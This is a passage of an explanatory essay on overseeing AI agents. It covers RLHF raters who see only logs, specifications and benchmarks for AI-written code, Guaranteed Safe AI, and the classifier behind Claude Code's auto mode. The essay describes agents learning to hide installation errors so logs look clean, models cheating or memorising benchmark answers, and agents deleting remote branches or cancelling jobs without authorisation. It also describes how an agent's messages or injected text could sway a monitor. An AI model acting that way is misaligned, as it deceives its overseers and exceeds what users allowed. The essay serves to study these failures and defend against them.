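| Log | Success | Failure, error suppressed | Failure, error logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A clean log earns 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, whatever happened on the machine, and a visible error earns −5. Training therefore rewards a failure that leaves a clean log.

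In RLHF, raters usually compare two runs instead of assigning numbers. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater prefers observation o to o′ with probability

σ(β[(BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number β measures how reliably the rater picks the option that seems better. With β = 1, the rater prefers a clean log to one that shows an error 99.99% of the time, and prefers a successful installation to a suppressed failure half the time.

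### What ratings leave undetermined

Suppose the designers know the belief matrix exactly and have unlimited comparisons. They still can't always work out what the rater values, because the comparisons depend on G only through BG. If G′ is a change in the values for which BG′ = 0, then G and G + G′ lead to identical ratings. The set of all such changes is the null space of B. In the example, it consists of the multiples of (1, −9, 0), so the following raters are indistinguishable:

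| Rater | Success | Failure, error suppressed | Failure, error logged | Rating of a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes all failures equally | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Hates concealment | 6 | −14 | −5 | 4 |
| Doesn't mind a failure that stays hidden | 4 | 4 | −5 | 4 |

For a system that knows B, training on these ratings doesn't favor any row over another. If the system settles on the last row, it will treat suppressing errors as acceptable.

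The ratings constrain G further if the value of a history is the sum of rewards for the states it passes through, as reinforcement learning usually assumes. Lang and colleagues prove that the ratings then determine G up to an additive constant and those members of the null space that can also be written as such sums, a set they call the ambiguity. The constant doesn't matter because it changes the value of every history by the same amount, which leaves the best behaviour the same.

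Sometimes the constraint removes the ambiguity entirely. In another example, an assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation logs nothing, so the rater can't distinguish it from a run that stopped after Python. But the histories that the rater can identify determine enough of the individual rewards to fix the values of these two runs as well. It can therefore be possible to work out from the ratings exactly how much the rater cares about a goal, even when the rater can't check from the log whether it was achieved.

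### Two ways to look better

Standard RLHF treats a rating of the log as a rating of the history behind it, without using the belief matrix, so it learns the score G_obs(h) = (BG)(obs(h)). An agent trained on this score aims to produce logs that would lead the rater to believe the history was good, much as the human simulator in the vault reports what a person would believe.

A policy is a rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Let J(π) be the average true value of runs under policy π, and J_obs(π) their average score under G_obs. Lang and colleagues split the rater's error on a history into an overestimate and an underestimate:

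E⁺(h) = max(0, G_obs(h) − G(h)) and E⁻(h) = max(0, G(h) − G_obs(h)).

Averaging these over the runs of a policy gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). A policy exhibits deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher, meaning that the rater overestimates it more and gives it better ratings. It exhibits overjustification if its Ē⁻ and true value J are both lower, meaning that the rater underestimates it less but gets a worse result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an hour with an adviser going over last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

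Their main theorem compares a truly optimal policy π\*, which is not optimal by the ratings, with a policy π_obs that is optimal by the ratings but not truly optimal. It says that π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to π\*, and possibly both. The proof is short. For any policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Since π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π\*, the left side is larger for π_obs. The right side must be larger too, so Ē⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or Ē⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

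To see this in the simple example, suppose a careful installation fails in 20% of runs and a careless one in 60%:

| Policy | True value J | Rated value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, errors logged | 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Careful, errors suppressed | 3 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Careless, errors suppressed | −1 | 4 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

Once the agent suppresses errors, every run gets a 4, so the ratings don't reward the agent for making the installation work. If working carefully takes any extra effort, training will favour the careless policy.

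Compared with the careful policy that logs its errors, the careless one exhibits deceptive inflation. By the definition it also exhibits overjustification, although it doesn't justify anything. Its Ē⁻ is lower only because it has fewer successes for the rater to underestimate. Similarly, in one of Lang and colleagues' experiments, an agent that skips the NumPy installation counts as overjustifying. The label "overjustification" is therefore a poor guide to what an agent is doing. "Deceptive" can also mislead, because the definition concerns the rater's errors, whether or not the agent intends them.

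The theorem assumes that each history produces one fixed observation. It also assumes that ratings follow the comparison formula, with expected values calculated from the rater's beliefs, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds a policy that is optimal by the learned score. Real raters don't calculate like this, but Lang and colleagues regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also leave out anything the agent tells the rater directly. An agent that can write "installation complete" has another way to influence ratings. But the theorem doesn't establish how often the best-rated policy is truly suboptimal, or by how much.

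The ratings can be wrong on average because the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes. If the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, the average rating would equal the average true value. A rater who knew that the careless agent always suppresses errors would give a clean log a 40% chance of success and rate it 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, which is correct on average. The same problem could arise if an overseer trained the backup agent on ratings of its log. Truncated copies might then account for more than one clean log in 17, because training favours whatever makes the log look good.

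### Suspicion is not a general cure

Being more suspicious when a log leaves something out may not be enough for raters. In the CUDA example, installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed installation.

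Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that silence means a hidden failure. If the agent logs errors normally, the average true value and the average rating are both 3.5. If it suppresses errors, the true value is 3 but the rating is 4.5, so training picks suppression. With these rewards, training stops favouring suppression when the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues trained agents at many settings, and the switch in behaviour matched the predicted threshold perfectly. If the rater doesn't mind concealment, so that a hidden failure carries the same penalty of 5 as any other, training favours suppression unless the rater is certain that silence means failure.

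Now suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which has a value of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure rates this policy at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An open attempt usually ends in a visible error and has a value of −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly. Training therefore produces overjustification without deceptive inflation. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because an error message looks better to the rater than silence.

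A more familiar version involves NumPy. A rater who doubts that a lack of output means success rates an agent higher if it turns on detailed logging, even though the rater would rather not read the long log.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning system the rater's belief matrix, which they knew exactly because the rater was simulated. In four test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the truly best policy, while the version with the matrix found it in three. In the fourth, the agent trained with the matrix still suppressed errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the values of those two outcomes, and the system could overvalue success with suppression. One of the three successful cases had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

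When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed matrix causes only a small error in the inferred values. But a rater with a log of several thousand lines doesn't assign a probability to every possible history, so most real tasks have no such matrix to approximate.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with a model closer to how people think, in which a rater cares about a limited number of high-level features, such as "the package works". Each history has each feature to some strength, and its value is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. The rater forms a belief about the strengths from an observation, then rates the observation by computing the same sum with the believed strengths.

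A human belief model describes both the actual strengths and the ones the rater believes, so that a rating can be attributed to what the rater thought had happened. If the designers of the robot hand had known that raters believed it was grasping the ball, they could have concluded that people like grasping, and rewarded actual grasps.

The installation example shows how the inference works. Use two features, "works" and "failed", with unknown values w and f. A clean log makes the rater believe in strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, and an error makes them believe in 0 and 1. The two ratings give

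0.9w + 0.1f = 4 and f = −5,

so w = 5. A suppressed failure actually has strengths 0 and 1, so its value is −5. The same ratings that would have taught the agent to hide errors now give the right value for a hidden error. They do so because the model assumes that a hidden failure is no worse than a visible one.

If the rater may also dislike concealment, the designer needs a third feature, "error hidden", with value c. The first equation becomes 0.9w + 0.1f + 0.1c = 4, which leaves two equations for three unknowns. The designer could get a third equation by showing the rater a constructed case in which the suppression is obvious. The new rating equals f + c, so the designer can solve for all three values. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. One sufficient condition is that the rater's beliefs, across all the observations they rate, span every combination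 of features that can occur.

With a complete model, a designer could recover the value of every possible history, including those the rater would misjudge. This also covers raters who see everything but lack the skill to judge it, such as a rater who has the full text of a proof and wrongly believes it is correct. The approach can therefore help with wrong translation as well as lost information.

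But Lang and Forré initially assume that the designer knows everything about the rater's process except how much each feature is worth. That includes the list of features, what the rater believes about them after each observation, and how strongly each feature is present in each actual history. The last is the most awkward for an overseer, because knowing that a failed installation is worth −5 is useful only if something can establish that the installation failed. In a test environment, a program may be able to inspect the machine, but then it might be simpler to show the rater the result.

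Since nobody has a list of all the features a person cares about, Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A designer can replace the true model with another that is complete and covers the true one. A model covers the true one if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows. This holds if weighted sums of the designer's features yield the rater's features, in a way that also matches the rater's beliefs about each observation. A longer list of features is more likely to cover the rater's, but it makes completeness harder to achieve because it adds unknowns, as "error hidden" did, and needs more varied ratings to determine them.

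Lang and Forré suggest that adapted foundation models (large models trained on broad data) could supply the features. They were encouraged by research on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of features that people can recognise, using linear maps like the ones covering requires. As with the vault, someone would have to show that the model's features translate into the rater's. The proposal is untested. Their paper is theoretical, and the earlier experiments used tiny environments, a simulated rater and beliefs that the researchers specified.

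The evidence that the problem exists in language models is stronger than the evidence that belief models would solve it. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained with RLHF misled people with limited time or competence to judge answers and programs. These people thought the models had performed better than they actually had.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that designers have to specify the possible beliefs by hand, and that such a list doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. Instead, they train an agent and a monitor against each other. The monitor reads the whole transcript and describes any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks the description, and the agent is penalised if the verifier confirms it. Li and colleagues prove that this leads to honest behaviour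 in finite settings, provided that the penalties outweigh the gains from deception and the verifier is accurate enough that a false report doesn't score better than a true one.

The tests used small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in role-playing, question-answering and online shopping tasks. In the role-playing task, the method reduced deception by 26% more than the strongest alternative, and the gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. These tests are more realistic than a simulated rater reading a four-line log, but the models are still far from the agents that companies deploy.

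In the installation example, such a monitor would see the command that suppresses errors, even if no record showed whether the installation had failed. Catching actual failures would require inspecting the machine. A suppressed failure earns 4 instead of −5, so if the overseer penalises only the failures it catches, the penalty must exceed 9 when it catches all of them and 18 when it catches half. A larger penalty would make up for a weaker monitor, but an honest agent would also lose more each time the verifier upheld a false accusation.

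## A program that passes its tests or its proof

For some tasks, a program can check the result directly, so an overseer doesn't need a rater's impression of a log. But someone first has to turn the goal into a condition the program can evaluate, which is easy to get wrong even for simple goals.

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that no number in the output may come before a smaller one. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer can rule this routine out by also requiring each number to appear in the output exactly as often as it does in the input. If the specification required only the same numbers, without counting them, a routine could drop a duplicate and turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

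For plain numbers, the two conditions allow exactly one correct output for each input, but for records they may allow several. If a shop sorts its orders by date, either of two orders from the same day can come first. The shop may not care, or it may expect them to stay in the sequence in which they arrived. This part of the goal is unclear until somebody asks the shop.

### What a proof establishes

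Testing the routine on a thousand lists leaves every other list unchecked, whereas a formal proof covers them all. Let pre(x) mean that x is an allowed input, and let post(x, y) mean that the specification accepts y as an output for x. A proof that a program f is correct establishes that

post(x, f(x)) holds for every x with pre(x).

A program called a proof checker checks each step of a proof, so the overseer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even understand it. This makes proofs attractive for code written by AI models, since an incorrect proof fails the check.

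The proof doesn't show that post is the right condition. Let B be the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce, S the set that the specification permits, and W the set that the user would accept. The user wants every pair in B to be in W, written B ⊆ W. The proof shows that B ⊆ S, which guarantees B ⊆ W only if S ⊆ W. If the specification is only "the output is in order", S ⊆ W is false, because S includes returning an empty list for the input 3, 1, 3 and W doesn't.

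A specification can also forbid something the user wants. If the programmer requires each number to be strictly greater than the one before it, no routine can sort a list with repeats. Programmers tend to notice this kind of mistake because they can't write a program that meets the specification. But when a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

### How well models write proved code

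Few programs come with proofs, because writing a proof takes people much more work than writing the program. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could take over this work. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. (In vibe coding, by contrast, a model writes code from a description in ordinary language.) The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages, about half of them new.

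Each task is a file with gaps where the program and the proof belong. The model fills the gaps, a script looks for known ways of cheating, and the proof checker examines the file. If the file fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with five attempts for most tasks. The script is necessary because these languages have legitimate ways to skip a proof. In Lean, for example, `sorry` stands in for a proof that the user hasn't written yet. The researchers also stopped the models from editing the specification, since a model could replace it with one that is always true.

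| Language | How the proofs work | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An automatic solver does much of the work, helped by hints in the code | 2,334 | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | As in Dafny | 2,166 | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | The author builds the proof with step-by-step commands | 2,361 | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

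Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Verus is harder than Dafny because its proofs must handle machine details, such as numbers that grow too large for their storage. They think models do worse in Lean because most of the Lean code in their training data is mathematics. Difficulty also varied greatly between tasks. On arithmetic with very large numbers, at least one model succeeded on 48% of the tasks in Dafny, but only 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

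These results are a year old and probably understate what current models can do. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the model is given the code and only has to supply hints for the proof, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Opus 4.1. The vericoding tasks are also small, typically needing under 100 lines of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses these tasks as its main broad benchmark and adds a second benchmark in which models complete or repair Lean proofs within a whole code repository.

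For an overseer, the more important result is that in about a quarter of the inspected solutions that passed the proof checker, the model had proved something other than what the task's author intended. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source of tasks. The specification was too weak in roughly 9% of them and a poor translation of the original in another 15%. When the specification was weak, models sometimes gave trivial solutions, which were correct for the task as written.

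On one group of tasks, the researchers also gave the models the description in ordinary language, and success rates didn't improve significantly. But success here means meeting the formal specification, so this measure wouldn't have shown whether the description led a model to write a program closer to what the author wanted.

### Checking the specification itself

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) regards the lack of good specifications as the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code. Intent formalization means translating an informal request into conditions that a machine can check. These can be a few example tests, assertions checked as the program runs, or a full specification for a proof.

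One of Lahiri's examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical model writes code that returns 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to remove every number that occurs more than once would expect 1, 3, 4. It is easy to specify either reading and prove that code meets it, but only the user knows which reading is right.

However, an overseer can find many bad specifications without asking the user much. The overseer starts with a few inputs and outputs known to be correct and checks that the specification accepts them, then damages the outputs and counts how many of these the specification rejects. This works even before the program is written. For the sorting routine, the input could be [3, 1, 3], with the correct output [1, 3, 3] and four wrong outputs, [3, 1, 3], [1, 3], [1, 1, 3] and the empty list.

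| Specification | Accepts the correct output? | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| In order, same numbers as the input | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| In order, each number as often as in the input | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Strictly increasing, each number as often as in the input | No | 4 of 4 |

The bottom row shows why both checks are needed, since a specification that rejects everything also rejects every wrong output. The score also depends on which wrong outputs one tries. If 3, 1, 3 were the only one, "in order" would get a perfect score. Lahiri says the wrong outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI models actually make, which is hard to arrange.

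This kind of check has caught mistakes that experts missed. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it. In the corrected version, an element must be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Across the whole evaluation, automated checks found three mislabelled specifications and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

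The same error is easy to make with the backup job from earlier. If the condition for deleting the originals is "every file on the second server matches its original", a server with no files on it meets the condition. The condition has to require a matching copy of every file on the list of originals.

Lahiri and colleagues built TiCoder to clarify ambiguous requests. A model writes several candidate programs, and the system looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user an example and asks whether the output is right. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user wants each shared element listed only once, they answer no, and the system discards the candidates that keep repeats.

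In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the effect is large. If all the candidates reflect the same misreading of the request, they don't differ, and the user never sees the question. The method also takes more computation for larger pieces of software, because finding the differences requires generating many long candidates.

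Specifications written by models are useful but far from complete. On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions that models generated from descriptions caught one bug in eight. An older tool that infers conditions from program runs missed some of those bugs. But Lahiri describes a system, 3DGen, that turned the written standards for 20 network formats into specifications and compiled those into programs that provably read the formats correctly. The goals there were unusually well defined, because the standards already describe the formats in detail. Most of the other successes involve self-contained functions. It is much less clear how to specify, for example, a program that responds to events in no fixed order, or a change to a system whose current behaviour nobody has specified.

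### Code that passes its tests and still needs work

Most software has tests instead of proofs. A test specifies what a program should do in a single case, and a set of tests, like a formal specification, can be too weak or too strict. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, have compared tests with the judgment of people who know the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. People had already completed these tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests that the agent didn't see. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, excluding several runs in which it had found the human solution online. The researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could use without changes.

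Four of these 15 attempts passed all the tests, but one of the four still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one usable, about a third of the time the original work took. They call these estimates very rough. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software.

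METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger and better-controlled study. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. A model gets a problem's description and the project's code, and its change counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. A proposed change is called a pull request, or PR, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes that five models wrote for about a fifth of the problems in the set.

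The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

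In the backup example, one clean log in 17 came from a failed copy. Here, about half of the passes are misleading if the goal is code that maintainers would merge. That goal is more demanding than fixing the problem, and maintainers rejected many changes for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. But they also rejected changes that broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

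Maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that "good enough to merge" is partly an unclear goal. On average, they judged these changes to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, so they seem to disagree mostly about the final details.

METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, without the feedback that a human contributor would normally get, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also saw some signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available at release.

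### Tests that reject correct code

METR also asked the maintainers to review 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution to only one of the problems, which suggests that the tests are rarely too strict. OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen an earlier set of problems, reached a much less favourable conclusion.

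OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution needn't have. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type annotations in Python code, and its tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so solutions that used a different name failed.

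In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, the original change to a mathematics library fixed three faults in one function. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the fault they had been told about and still failed.

These findings don't necessarily contradict METR's. OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find bad tests. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, though the problems OpenAI didn't audit may include more faulty ones. METR's check covered only 27 problems, in three projects. Also, a change that failed a faulty test may still have been incorrect.

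If a test requires something that nobody could work out from the description, passing it is suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

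It later withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers also reviewed the same tasks, with five engineers on each, and judged 249 to be broken.

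Some of these tests were again too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes could come from weak tests, lucky guesses at unstated requirements, or memory, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

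Both kinds of error arise because these benchmarks take their tests from real projects. A developer writes tests to check one particular change, so they can depend on the names in that change and miss cases the developer had no reason to worry about. Making such tests uniformly stricter would catch more bad solutions but also reject more good ones. The tests need specific repairs, such as removing the dependence on `get_annotation` and adding a case that an incomplete solution fails.

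### When the goal is in the physical world

A sorting routine's specification concerns only its input and output, but many goals concern what happens afterwards. For example, one can prove that a controller never sends a motor more than a certain voltage, but to prove that the robot never hits anyone, one needs a description of how voltage turns into movement and where people might be. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around such proofs. Their design has three components:

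- A world model describes mathematically what the AI's outputs could lead to.
- A safety specification says which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model determines H, the set of possible histories, and the proof covers only those histories. If the model for the backup job leaves out full disks, a plan can be proved safe and still destroy the records the first time a disk fills up.

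Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They answer in part that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Reaching 99% for 10,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million. The value of ε can't come from the proof, so someone has to estimate it from observations of the real system.

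Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only be seriously dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This seems right, but the proposal also needs a model that people can inspect and use to state their safety requirements. The SmartVault's predictor had an accurate model that its owner couldn't read. Dalrymple and colleagues want models that experts can audit, and they acknowledge that for human behaviour there may be a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility.

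They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This helps an overseer, who can look for missing histories more easily in a written model than in an unstated one.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, quotes one critic, Andrew Dickson, who gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but nobody could prove that the lander would touch down safely or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also objects that predicting anything about the relevant parts of the world would first require detailed data about their state.

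The defence is that the model needs to be cautious rather than exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature itself. More generally, the model can allow a set of histories H′ that includes every history that can really happen (the set H) and perhaps many others. A plan that is safe in every history in H′ is then safe in every history in H. Complete data about the starting conditions is therefore unnecessary, as long as H′ covers all the possibilities.

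But a cautious model makes it harder to prove that anything is safe. If the model for the backup job allows any disk to fail at any moment, no plan that deletes the originals is provably safe, however many copies the agent makes first. To approve any deletion, the overseer has to make some assumption about disks, such as that two in different buildings won't fail on the same day. The proof is then only as reliable as this assumption, which is roughly Dickson's point.

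*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a further safeguard in case the model is wrong. A monitor can watch for events the model doesn't allow and, if one occurs, hand control to a simpler, more cautious system. The verifier then only has to prove that the simpler system could still recover over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that everything will go well for a year. This design is sensible for something like a chemical plant, where an operator can usually shut a process down. It works less well for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the records.

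People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how to produce a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. Hardly any message will be provably safe if the set includes obeying any persuasive message, but if that behaviour is left out, the proof won't cover an AI persuasive enough to cause it.

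## A coding agent whose commands are checked against the user's request

People rarely write a specification before asking an agent to tidy up a code repository. They type a sentence, and whoever approves the agent's commands has to compare each command with that sentence.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run shell commands, edit files and send code to shared servers. At first it asked the user for permission before each command or edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these requests. People who see so many prompts stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Some users switched off permission checks. In auto mode, a language model used as a classifier, instead of the user, allows or blocks each risky action before it runs.

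New sessions on several subscription plans started in auto mode from 14 August, as Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Decision |
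|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and anything the user's own rules allow | Allowed |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | Allowed, because the user can review the changes through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external services and files outside the project | The classifier decides |

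Auto mode suspends any user rules that allow almost any command, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that forbid an action or require prompting the user first still apply before the classifier runs.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise the same model gets the same input again, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision. This keeps compute use low because most actions pass the first stage, and the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

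The session continues after an action is blocked. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

### Authorised, or merely useful

The classifier first compares an action with more than 20 rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion and changes to shared systems. It then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already declares. Finally, it considers whether the user authorised the action.

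By default, a user's message authorises only what it specifies, and anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An action can therefore serve the user's goal and still fail the check. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to cancel it. The agent had only guessed that this was the job the user meant, and it could have belonged to somebody else.

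Another incident began with a request to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Programmers keep local branches on their own computers and remote branches on a shared server, where colleagues may be using them. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select the old ones and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, the check should go like this:

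1. The deletion is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier.
2. The first stage flags it as destructive.
3. The second stage finds that a block rule covers it and no exception applies.
4. The classifier looks for authorisation. The user asked for a clean-up but didn't mention remote branches, and may have meant only the local ones. Deleting a whole batch by pattern was the agent's idea.
5. The classifier blocks the command. The agent can then list the branches it has in mind and ask.

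If the user replies by naming three remote branches to delete, a command that deletes those three is authorised. The same command can therefore get different verdicts in different conversations. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege various defences leave open to agents, found in a test that auto mode allowed every call presented when the user's own message asked for it. By August 2026, however, Anthropic had put sending code or secrets to outside parties in a category that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

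Google uses a different standard for the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's stated goal and can veto the action. The critic sees only a description of the action, not the raw content of web pages, so text an attacker has planted on a page can't influence it directly.

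The critic therefore tests whether an action is relevant, which is a weaker requirement than authorisation. Deleting old remote branches is relevant to a request to clean up old branches, whether or not the user authorised it. Paying for a T-shirt is relevant to a request for one, but the user may want to see the price first. Chrome handles this with separate confirmations. The agent should pause before actions such as completing a purchase or sending a message, and it needs the user's permission to visit banking or medical sites. Parker gives no error rates, so the critic's accuracy can't be compared with auto mode's.

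### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results mainly because files and web pages can contain an attacker's instructions (prompt injection). A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.

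Anthropic also tried other combinations:

| What the classifier reads | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and the tool results | Worse at judging overreaching actions |
| Tool calls only | Fewest dangerous actions missed, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for |

Anthropic doesn't give figures for the two rejected versions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse even though this removed no information, which suggests wrong translation. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and lets the agent's own account influence the verdict more.

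When the classifier saw the tool calls alone, without the user's messages, it could judge actions only by how dangerous they looked, and it missed fewer overreaching ones. So the user's messages help it allow legitimate actions, but they also lead it to allow some that it should block.

If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query's results or made it up. A user's "yes, go ahead" may also be hard to interpret when the classifier doesn't see the question.

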